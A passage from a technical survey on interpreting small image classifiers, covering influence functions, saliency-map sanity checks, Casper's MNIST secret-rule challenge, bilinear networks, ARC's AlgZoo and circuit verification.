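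The smallest network had the best influence estimates, but Basu and colleagues left it out of the CIFAR-10 tests because its accuracy on those photographs was poor. Rosenfeld's formula gives a network of about this size an error of 44% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy gap therefore limited which networks they could test.

The networks in the table differ in many ways, so Basu and colleagues also varied one property at a time. They used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough for them to compute H exactly. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and increased the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. The researchers think this curvature is part of the reason the approximation fails in deep networks.

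Weight decay had a large but inconsistent effect. Removing it lowered the correlation for the small MNIST network's highest-loss digit from 0.87 to 0.35, but raised the correlation for the 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69. In another experiment with the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test digit, and they were much lower for training digits with little influence. Koh and Liang's result therefore holds mainly for the most influential training images.

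On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network had correlations below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But retraining may be a poor standard there. When they trained the network a little longer with all 1.2 million photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change large enough to easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

### What the estimates measure

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, proposed a different standard and traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources. Retraining from random weights can end at a different minimum from the original one. Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the trained ones, while retraining has no such restriction. If the original training stopped early, retraining also continues it, which changes the weights for reasons unrelated to the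 missing image. The other two sources are calculation errors, one from treating the network's response as linear and one from approximating H⁻¹g. For most of the neural networks tested, these calculation errors were at least ten times smaller than the other differences.

They therefore defined a quantity that the estimates should match, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights θ that minimises

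(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(f(θ, x), t) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the trained weights and N is the number of training images. D measures how far the network's outputs f on the training images have moved from their present values. The middle term reduces the weight given to image x with label t, and removing the image completely means setting ε = 1/N. The last term, with damping λ, keeps the weights close to θˢ. The PBRF thus describes how the trained network would change if it had to give up one image while keeping its other predictions nearly the same.

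Bae and colleagues removed random training digits from a tenth of MNIST and compared the estimates with the PBRF and with two kinds of retraining. These are ordinary correlations between the changes in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from the original random weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
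| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG, 13 layers | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| Residual, 20 layers | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual retraining figures are very noisy because the team made only 20 removals per network. They are also low, partly because the team removed random digits, whereas Basu's team removed the most influential ones. The match with the PBRF is much better and does not consistently worsen with network size. AlexNet, a large network, has the highest correlation, while the 20-layer residual network, which usually has only about 270,000 parameters, has the lowest. The match is weaker for the order of the images, where LeNet's rank correlation is only 0.52.

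The two teams also disagree about depth. In fully connected networks on MNIST, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the sources of mismatch. Wider networks had a smaller straight-line error, which fits earlier findings that networks behave more linearly as they get wider.

The reply is convincing about the calculation, but it changes what the result explains. The PBRF can help find mislabelled training images, because an image that strongly affects the present network is worth checking whatever retraining would show. But finding out whether the network would have recognised a digit if it had never trained on a certain image still requires retraining, because the estimates predict that poorly.

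Even retraining may not give a clear answer for a single network. In Jordan's experiment, two networks trained the same way on all of CIFAR-10 each made about 210 mistakes that the other did not. The effect of removing one photograph would have to stand out from this variation.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) said it was unclear why influence functions are fragile and examined the procedures used to validate their estimates. *Under the Influence*, another controlled evaluation, appeared in November 2026. MNIST results could also look too good for a separate reason. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) derives, for a simple network, that small changes to a test image disturb influence estimates more as the number of input values grows, and an MNIST digit has only about a quarter as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph.

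### Saliency maps and random weights

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, or how fast the score changes when the pixel changes. No experiment can produce the correct map for comparison, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced tests that can show that a map is wrong.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the saliency maps before and after. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the trained network learned. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

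The tests used three kinds of network. The largest was Inception v3, a convolutional network with about 24 million parameters trained on ImageNet. The others were a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Both exceed the limit of one million parameters for a small network. Judging by the layer sizes, the fully connected network has 5.7 million parameters and the convolutional one has between 1.1 and 3.3 million, depending on how it treats the edges of the image. On MNIST the convolutional network made 80 mistakes, about as many as LeNet-5 in 1998.

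The clearest failure was guided backpropagation, which calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, in any of the networks or datasets. For a network trained to estimate age from X-rays of bones, the map was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced with random weights. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, passed this test.

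Some methods multiply the gradient by the image. When researchers randomized a network's weights, the signs of the values in these methods' maps changed almost at once, but the maps still looked like the original object. MNIST exaggerates this resemblance because its background pixels are zero. Multiplying them by any gradient gives zero, so even a meaningless gradient produces a picture of the digit. Someone who judged these methods by eye on MNIST alone would overestimate them.

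Adebayo and colleagues also explain why a convolutional network can produce a plausible map without training. In a network with one 3×3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active, so evenly coloured areas get a uniform value and edges stand out. This is why some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that doesn't use a neural network.

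The main results were the same for MNIST networks and Inception v3, even though the MNIST networks were far from the record. This is probably because guided backpropagation fails the test because of its rule, which is the same in a network of any size. Influence functions, by contrast, depend on an approximation whose accuracy changes with the shape of the loss. Small networks are therefore better for testing whether a method's rule is flawed than for testing how accurate an approximation is.

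The test could give the same result on small and large networks even if it were flawed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the data. In its experiments, networks learned to name only one of the two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape. Guided backpropagation marked the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. The original verdict may therefore be partly due to the use of images with a single main object, as in both MNIST and ImageNet.

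*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights, which supports the original result. The test is still used on newer architectures. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer designed to be interpretable.

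### Whether stronger networks are easier to explain

The networks in these experiments may also differ in how easy they are to explain. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes a curve Olah drew of how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Olah then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret because each coefficient shows what one input contributes. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret. Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer, until about human-level performance. Beyond that, Olah expects the concepts to stay precise but become increasingly unfamiliar to people.

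Olah gives the example of InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only about a tenth as many parameters, so interpretability seems to vary with how well a network performs rather than how large it is.

Olah called the summary *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* "pretty accurate" in its comments, but the researcher Daniel Filan later found the evidence weak. Filan argued that a network's concepts may look close to human ones, but that this is hard to trust without knowing how the network constructs them. Concepts that are easy to understand may also be hard to find, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover a person's simple ideas from the wiring of the brain.

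Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether researchers could test the idea by fully translating a toy network of 100 neurons into readable code. Gabriel Goh, from Olah's team, replied that they were working on a fairly sophisticated vision model instead. Goh's test for a faithful translation was whether it could replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. On MNIST, this test alone would be weak, because two classifiers can have the same error rate but misclassify different digits.

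The curve has no units, but test error gives a rough idea of where small networks might fall on it. On MNIST, a linear classifier would be at the easy end and LeNet-1 perhaps in the dip. A network with 130,000 parameters comes within a few dozen mistakes of the record, so it should be past the dip. On CIFAR-10, Ho-Phuoc's students had an error of 6.1%. DenseCNN, with 300,000 parameters, has an error of 8.5%, so it would still be on the way up. The 32-layer residual network trained with AutoAugment has an error of 4.5%, so it should be near the peak. In 2019 these placements would have been guesses based on a sketch, but researchers have since tested the curve on small networks.

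### Varied training data

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues emphasised the training data instead. They trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, and looked for features, patterns that parts of the network respond to. In the third of five convolutional layers they found clear features for coins, enemies and other objects. The levels differed in where these objects were placed. The researchers therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features when its training data are varied enough, and seldom does otherwise. The variety must be of the same kind as the features, so varied arrangements of objects should lead to clear features for objects, but not for simpler visual patterns. With too little variety, a network can memorise its training examples without developing features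 that also work on new ones.

To test this, they trained networks on different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features made sense. The table averages two networks per row, and the last column also averages the two researchers' scores.

| Training levels | Completed training levels | Completed new levels | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% |
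| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

Performance on the training levels hardly changed, while performance on new levels and interpretability both rose. The interpretability ratings are subjective, and for the networks trained on 100 levels they ranged from 4% to 53%. Hilton and colleagues, who call the hypothesis "highly unproven", add that the raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

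Their own attempt to generate images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network also complicates it. The technique works well on ImageNet networks, but here it produced only clouds of colour, even when they varied the appearance of the game's objects. They suspect that the game requires so little vision that the network can rely on small groups of pixels. If so, variety helps only when the task makes the network use it.

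For MNIST, the hypothesis gives less reason than Olah's curve to expect interpretable features. The digits vary mainly in their strokes, so a network might learn clear stroke features but little else that is easy to interpret, even if its error is close to the record. CIFAR-10's photographs vary much more, which should favour clear features, but larger networks can memorise the whole training set. If altering the training images counts as adding variety, AutoAugment should make features clearer without changing the network's size. The 32-layer residual network would be a good test case, since AutoAugment removed about 320 of its mistakes.

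### A smaller replacement for MNIST

MNIST's uniformity also makes it a weak test for comparing types of network. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, objects that linear, fully connected and convolutional models all reach between 94% and just over 99% accuracy. Greydanus also considers MNIST unnecessarily large for quick experiments and hard to modify, because researchers can't control the noise or position of the digits as they were originally written.

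Greydanus defends small testbeds, comparing them to the fruit flies that geneticists studied long before they sequenced the human genome. Dropout, the Adam optimizer and other methods began as MNIST experiments before researchers applied them to larger networks. Greydanus proposes an even smaller alternative to MNIST, called MNIST-1D, in which each example is a line of 40 numbers instead of 784 pixels. A program makes each example from one of ten 12-point templates that resemble the digits when plotted. It pads, shifts and scales the template, adds noise and a slope, and reduces the result to 40 points. The standard version has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

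| Accuracy | Linear | Fully connected | Convolutional | Experienced person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| MNIST-1D | 32% | 68% | 94% | 96% |
| MNIST-1D, points shuffled | 32% | 68% | 56% | about 30% |

In the last row, putting the points of every example in the same scrambled order makes no difference to the fully connected network but lowers the convolutional network's accuracy by 38 percentage points. This confirms what Simard's team argued in 2003 about scrambled pixels.

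The complaint about MNIST depends partly on how one measures the gap. Its models are close together in percentage points, but on 10,000 test images, 94% accuracy means 600 mistakes and 99% means 100. In Simard's experiments with bent digits, the fully connected network made 70 mistakes and the convolutional one made 40, which is a clear difference. MNIST can separate the models, but only within the last percent of accuracy, where its 15 doubtful labels matter. MNIST-1D separates them by at least 26 percentage points, far more than the uncertainty of a test with 1,000 examples.

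Greydanus used the dataset to study questions that take a lot of compute to investigate at full size, including why some pruned networks train so well. The experiments took two days of work. A network with 92% of its weights removed kept its advantage when the examples were reversed but lost much of it when their points were shuffled. In its first layer, the surviving weights were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Pruning had apparently given a fully connected network some of the local structure that convolutional networks have by design.

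Another experiment located the peak of double descent. With squared error as the loss, the peak came where the number of parameters equalled the number of training examples times the number of outputs, or 40,000 for the standard training set. With the more common log-likelihood loss, it came where the number of parameters equalled the number of training examples, or 4,000.

*Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) shows that researchers still use MNIST-1D to compare types of network, but results on it don't always carry over to images. Greydanus had a program learn the nonlinear function that a network applies after each layer. On MNIST-1D, the learned function clearly beat the standard choices, but convolutional networks that used it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had only a middling test loss.

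## Attempts to explain whole small networks, 2023 to 2026

Influence functions and saliency maps explain single answers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the whole algorithm a trained network carries out, using its weights and activations (the numbers its units produce for a given image). Researchers have largely done this for an MNIST network trained on an invented rule, and for shallow MNIST networks whose special design makes the weights readable. But they have not yet fully explained one network with only 432 parameters. How hard a network is to explain depends more on its design, its training and the standard for a complete explanation than on its size or test error.

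### A secret rule for digits

In February 2023, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper argued that the field was working on problems that were too easy, because researchers picked tasks whose solutions they already knew. As a harder test, Casper invented a rule that labels about half of the MNIST images 1 and the rest 0, trained a small convolutional network on these labels, and published the network without the rule. Contestants had to recover the rule and show how the network computes it.

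They got four hints: there were two labels, the network had 95.58% test accuracy, the rule could be stated in one sentence, and a certain picture of a handwritten 1 might help. Casper and Neel Nanda, another researcher in the field, promised to donate $750 to charity for the first solution.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found it during a hackathon, in five steps:

1. The network computes a score for each label and picks the higher one, so only the difference between the scores matters. Subtracting one set of output weights from the other gave a single number for each of the 200 units in the last hidden layer, showing how strongly it favours label 1.
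2. They plotted the activations of these units along the two directions in which they vary most, which captured about 90% of the variation. The points formed a V. Images that the network labelled 0 were at the corner, and images that it labelled 1 lay along the two arms. There were apparently two different ways to earn label 1.
3. For each unit, they generated an image that activates it strongly. The units behind one arm produced shapes like a 1, and those behind the other arm produced the same shape in negative.
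4. They added the hint picture to the plot, and it landed at the far end of one arm. The image furthest out on the other arm was a 0, which led nowhere at first. The negative of the hint picture, however, matched that arm perfectly.
5. By trial and error, they found a formula that separates the two labels.

The formula multiplies each pixel of an image by the matching pixel of the hint, minus one half, and adds up the results:

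s = Σ image pixel × (hint pixel − 0.5)

An image gets the label 0 if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and the label 1 otherwise. Ink on the hint's stroke raises s, and ink anywhere else lowers it. So s is high when an image looks like this particular 1, and low when it has a lot of ink where the 1 is blank. A large 0 has a lot of ink there, which probably explains why one sat at the end of the second arm. Casper confirmed the solution. The secret rule gives the label 1 to images that closely resemble either the handwritten 1 or its negative.

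### Tests by intervention

Finding the rule did not prove that the network computes it in the proposed way. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn hypothesized that 48 of the 200 units detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing. All the active units push towards label 1, so the network outputs label 0 when neither group responds.

They first tried switching off a group by setting its units to zero. This failed because the units that detect the negative normally contribute less than zero when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero pushed almost every image towards label 1. The researchers then set each unit to its lowest value on the dataset. For images resembling the negative, switching off the 31 units reduced performance to chance, while switching off the 48 had hardly any effect. For images resembling the 1, the results were reversed, as the hypothesis predicts.

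The strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a different image for which the hypothesis predicts the same behaviour. The 121 idle units got values from random images. A detector predicted to be inactive got its value from any other image with the same prediction, and one predicted to be active got its value from an image with a similar s. With all these replacements made at once, the network still gave 93% to 94% of the images the same label. If the hypothesis had been worthless, the figure would have been near 50%.

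### The rule or the network

The formula reproduces 96.2% of the network's labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn think the remaining 3.8% are probably the network's mistakes, since its labels differ from the true rule on 4.4% of the test images. If so, they explained the rule and how the network approximates it, but not the 442 test images where the approximation fails.

Casper had deliberately left the network imperfect, because real networks seldom learn a neat rule, and asked for the program that generated the labels. But the mistakes are part of what the network computes, and they can have a pattern. In a companion challenge, Casper trained a small transformer on an invented rule about pairs of whole numbers. It had 97.27% accuracy on the pairs held back from training, and its mistakes all lay near curved parts of the boundary between the two labels. The rule alone doesn't predict where those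 mistakes fall, but an account of how the network approximates a curve might.

A perfect description of the task predicts every answer a network gets right and none that it gets wrong. For the slimmed SimpleNet, it would fail on only 28 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, so someone could match 99.72% of the network's answers by listing the correct labels, without looking at a single weight. Agreement with a network's answers is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation when the network is close to the record, and more of the evidence has to come from interventions like those on Casper's network. On CIFAR-10, the 32-layer residual network trained with AutoAugment makes 450 mistakes, which allow a stronger test, although many of them would probably change if someone retrained the network.

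### Networks with readable weights

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed the digit images, a hint and some good guesses to find Casper's rule. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found it from the weights alone, but only after training a different kind of network on the rule.

In an ordinary network, the nonlinear function after each weighted sum makes the weights hard to read. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so a unit affects the answer for some images and drops out for others. With 200 units there are up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of active units, each with its own effective weights. A bilinear layer has no such function. Each of its units computes two weighted sums of the inputs x and multiplies them:

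g(x) = (w · x)(v · x)

Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of products of two inputs. The score for one class, such as the digit 5, is a weighted sum of the units, so it has the same form:

score = Σ Q_ij x_i x_j

Q is a table with one weight for each pair of inputs. Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, averaging Q_ij and Q_ji leaves the score unchanged and makes the table symmetric. A theorem of linear algebra then splits the table into separate patterns p_k, called eigenvectors, each with a strength λ_k, its eigenvalue:

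score = Σ λ_k (p_k · x)²

To compute the score, one compares the image with each pattern, squares the match, multiplies it by the pattern's strength and adds up the results. With two inputs and a score of 2x₁x₂, for example, the split is

2x₁x₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

One pattern raises the layer's output when both inputs are high, and the other lowers it when the inputs differ. The patterns don't interact, and their contributions add up exactly to the output. A researcher can calculate the patterns without running the network on any image.

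### Patterns in the digits

Pearce and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one bilinear layer between two linear ones. Judging by the layer sizes, such a network has roughly 420,000 to 510,000 parameters at a width of 300, the standard width in an earlier paper on the method, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024).

Many of the strongest patterns look like whole digits or single strokes. For the digit 5, the top two positive patterns respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Negative patterns, such as an upward curve at the top right, count against a 5.

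The patterns can also explain a mistake. One network classified a 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep, straight diagonal matched the strongest pattern for 7 better than the patterns for 2, which respond to curved strokes. This explanation follows directly from the weights, and Casper's formula could not provide one like it.

Keeping only the ten strongest patterns per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. That could still mean nearly 100 more mistakes in 10,000, a large increase for a network that makes fewer than 200. But the later paper reports a loss of 0.01% with a handful of patterns.

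Similar patterns also appear in networks trained from different random weights. On a scale where 1 means identical, the strongest patterns of two such networks had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and larger networks tended to have more similar patterns. Between a network of width 30, which has about 26,000 parameters, and one of width 300, the similarity was only 0.5 to 0.6, although patterns with that similarity could still look alike.

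The training method affected how readable the patterns were, sometimes without changing the error rate. Under standard training, networks had noisy patterns with large values at the edges of the image, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise during training removed these and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well made the patterns even cleaner but returned accuracy to its original level.

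For Casper's task, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the secret rule and decomposed the difference between its two output scores into patterns, each with an eigenvalue. One pattern, the target digit, had a large eigenvalue, and the rest were close to zero. Because the network squares an image's match with this pattern, a matching image and its negative both score highly, as the rule requires. The result is impressive because it needed neither data nor hints, but the task suits a bilinear network unusually well. The method doesn't work on Casper's original network, so researchers can't use it directly to explain an existing network.

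### What readable designs cost

The bilinear MNIST networks made between 166 and 195 mistakes per 10,000 digits, compared with 28 for the slimmed SimpleNet. The bilinear layer need not explain much of this difference, because the networks also had no convolution and trained on undistorted digits. Simard's ordinary fully connected network made 160 mistakes under those conditions. Pearce and colleagues compared the bilinear design with a standard alternative in language models. The alternative needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss, but the difference nearly vanished when both trained for the same time.

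Depth is the more serious problem. Splitting a second layer turns each of its patterns into a new set of patterns in the first layer, so a network of width 300 has up to 300² = 90,000 patterns per digit with two layers and up to 27 million with three. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) introduces χ-nets, which are deep networks related to bilinear networks and whose hidden dimensions can be ranked efficiently. Its experiments use small models, and it predicts that interactions between many layers will be harder to interpret.

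*Compositional Function Networks* (2025) shows that a readable design can sacrifice more accuracy on a harder task. Its networks reach about 97% accuracy on MNIST, but a convolutional version reaches only 85.11% on CIFAR-10, or 1,489 mistakes. A hybrid reaches 96.24%, about a thousand more correct answers, by adding standard neural-network components, which are the hardest parts to read. The paper explains the hybrid in terms of the role of each major component.

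### Unexplained at 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has a much stricter standard for an explanation. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple artificial tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden units after each one.

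ARC treats explaining a network as estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of testing it on examples. A good method should come at least as close to the true accuracy as random testing does with the same amount of computation. For a full understanding, ARC also measures an explanation's surprise in bits. Each fact about the weights that the explanation relies on and that could have turned out otherwise adds to the total. For example, a sign that could have been plus or minus adds one bit. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

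| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

The smallest of these networks shows what a complete explanation looks like. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair falls into. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. This implies an error rate of

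1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. The explanation contains 14 bits of surprise for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. The total of 40 bits is plausibly what training had to supply.

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking every region is hopeless for the 432-parameter network. ARC's researchers looked for meaningful units instead. They found that one unit roughly stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and that several others compute the maximum with one of the numbers left out. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these units help to locate the top two. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they could account for only 5 of the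 trained network's 16 hidden units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC could not derive the trained network's accuracy from its weights.

LeNet-1, among the smallest networks with a respectable MNIST score, has about seven times as many parameters. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution wouldn't satisfy ARC either, because it doesn't derive the 95.58% accuracy of Casper's network from the network's weights. Their explanation can still be correct, and it did predict what would happen when they switched off particular units, which is often what a researcher wants to know.

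ARC's standard is also hard to apply to images. The AlgZoo lists contain random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so a researcher can calculate how often each case occurs. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of handwritten digits, and estimating MNIST accuracy to ARC's standard would require one or a substitute.

### More than one valid explanation

A tiny network can also have several valid explanations, and researchers have no agreed criterion for choosing between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, meaning subsets of its parts that do the job on their own, and the search found several valid explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) raises the same problem for features, because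 one set of activations can split into features in more than one way. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

Researchers can still rule out bad explanations, and small networks allow unusually strict tests. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The usual method sets the activation of one part at a time to zero and permanently removes that part if the output scores stay nearly the same on a sample of images. But a circuit that matches the network on those images may not match it on slightly different ones.

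Hadad and colleagues therefore connected each circuit and the full network to the same input and used a verification program that can prove statements about every image within a small distance of a given one. They removed a part only if the program could prove that the scores would stay close for all those images. The table compares the two methods, with 100 circuits for each. The parts are single units on MNIST and convolutional filters on CIFAR-10.

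| | MNIST, sampled images | MNIST, proof | CIFAR-10, sampled images | CIFAR-10, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average parts in a circuit | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Circuits that hold for all nearby images | 19.2% | 100% | 46.5% | 100% |
| Average time per circuit | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |

The 100% is true by design, since the method only accepts circuits it can prove correct. The low figures for sampled images matter more. Four out of five MNIST circuits that looked right were wrong somewhere very close to the images used to find them, and adding about three parts was enough to fix this. Verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so researchers can only check circuits this thoroughly in small networks.

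### Whether stronger models have clearer parts

Olah's curve predicts that stronger networks are easier to explain, up to about human level. If that were true, a small network's gap to the record would make it harder to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this prediction in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine ImageNet networks that ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

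The study measured how well people could predict what a single unit responds to. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least, then picked which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

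With natural photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret than GoogLeNet. When participants saw computer-generated images instead of photographs, their scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose. Training on more images didn't make networks easier to interpret overall, which counts against a simple version of the diversity hypothesis. But in the two networks trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearer than early ones.

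The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the ones that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, scores dropped sharply, and with computer-generated examples they fell almost to chance.

This is good evidence against the idea that scale alone makes units clearer, but it doesn't test the part of Olah's curve where small networks would be. Even GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) has seven times as many parameters as the largest network that counts as small here. The comparison also leaves out AlexNet, which Olah considered harder to interpret than GoogLeNet. Finally, the test assumes that single units are the right thing to interpret, but in the bilinear networks each pattern combines many units.

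Such a test would cost much less on a small network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. A 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 with the usual layer widths has 1,136 filters, so testing them all would cost about $4,000 at the same rate.

### What the gap implies for a testbed

One argument for studying small MNIST networks is that they classify almost every digit correctly. The slimmed SimpleNet makes 28 mistakes and the record ensemble makes 9, so both get at least 9,963 of the 10,000 test digits right. Explaining how the small network classifies these digits would then explain most of what any model does on MNIST.

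This holds for a network's answers but not necessarily for how it reaches them. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, show this on SVHN, a set of photographed digits that is harder than MNIST. They trained a network to classify any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing its outputs with the original network's on normal images did not reveal the change. Their measure, tensor similarity, detected it from the weights. Tensor similarity equals 1 only if two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. It works only for bilinear networks and their relatives.

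The bilinear MNIST results support a weaker version of the argument. Networks of the same design learn similar patterns from one run to the next and, to a lesser extent, across sizes. Having the same answers on 9,963 digits doesn't show whether a convolutional network or the record ensemble uses anything like these patterns.

A common objection is that MNIST needs too few features to be a serious test. A linear classifier gets about 90% of digits right, ten patterns per digit are nearly enough for a bilinear network, and Casper's rule needs only one. A method that works on such a network might fail on one with thousands of features to separate. This worry is justified, because influence functions did well on a network with 2,600 parameters and much worse on one with 44,000.

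But the objection applies only when a method succeeds. A failure on MNIST counts more heavily against a method because the task is so simple, as with the circuits that broke on nearby images. AlgZoo's tasks are far simpler than MNIST, and ARC's researchers still could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. Testing a method on a small MNIST network can therefore reveal that it doesn't work, but success there is poor evidence that it will work elsewhere. This would still be true if the network made 19 fewer mistakes and matched the record.

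On CIFAR-10, the gap is a more serious problem. The 32-layer network trained with AutoAugment misclassifies about 410 more photographs than the record-holder. Classifying these photographs correctly may require features that only larger models have learned, such as one for an unusual view of a deer. A method tested on the small network would never be tested on such features.

Variation between training runs and problems with labels explain some of the gap. In Jordan's experiment, a retrained network avoided about 38% of the first one's mistakes. If the share is similar for the 32-layer network, retraining would avoid about 170 of its 450 mistakes, so those can't be due to features that a network of this size is unable to learn. A few dozen others involve wrong or ambiguous labels. That leaves perhaps 250 photographs on which the small network may lack something it needs. Better training can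 supply what is missing without adding parameters, as AutoAugment did.

### One method across a series of sizes

To find out what the larger networks add, a researcher could apply one method, such as the search for circuits, to a series of networks that differ only in width:

1. Train the 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at a quarter, half, one, two and four times its usual width, which gives about 29,000 to 7.4 million parameters. Train 20 copies of each, so that luck in training averages out.
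2. Pick the photographs that at least 19 of the widest networks get right and at most one of the networks at the usual width gets right. For comparison, pick photographs of the same classes that nearly all the networks get right.
3. Search for circuits on both groups of photographs, with the same settings at every width. For the narrowest networks, use a verification program, if it can handle them, to check how often the circuits fail on nearby images.
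4. For each filter in a wide network's circuit, look for a filter in the narrower networks that responds to the same photographs.
5. Repeat the experiment without AutoAugment, which changes the error rate but not the size.

If nearly all the filters have counterparts in the narrower networks, the small networks have the right features but use them less reliably. A method that explains a small network would then have been tested on most of what it would need to explain in a larger one. If the circuits for the difficult photographs depend on filters without a counterpart, the larger networks' accuracy depends partly on features the small ones lack, and results from small CIFAR-10 networks should be given less weight. If AutoAugment changes the circuits more than width does, researchers should choose a testbed by its error rate rather than its parameter count.

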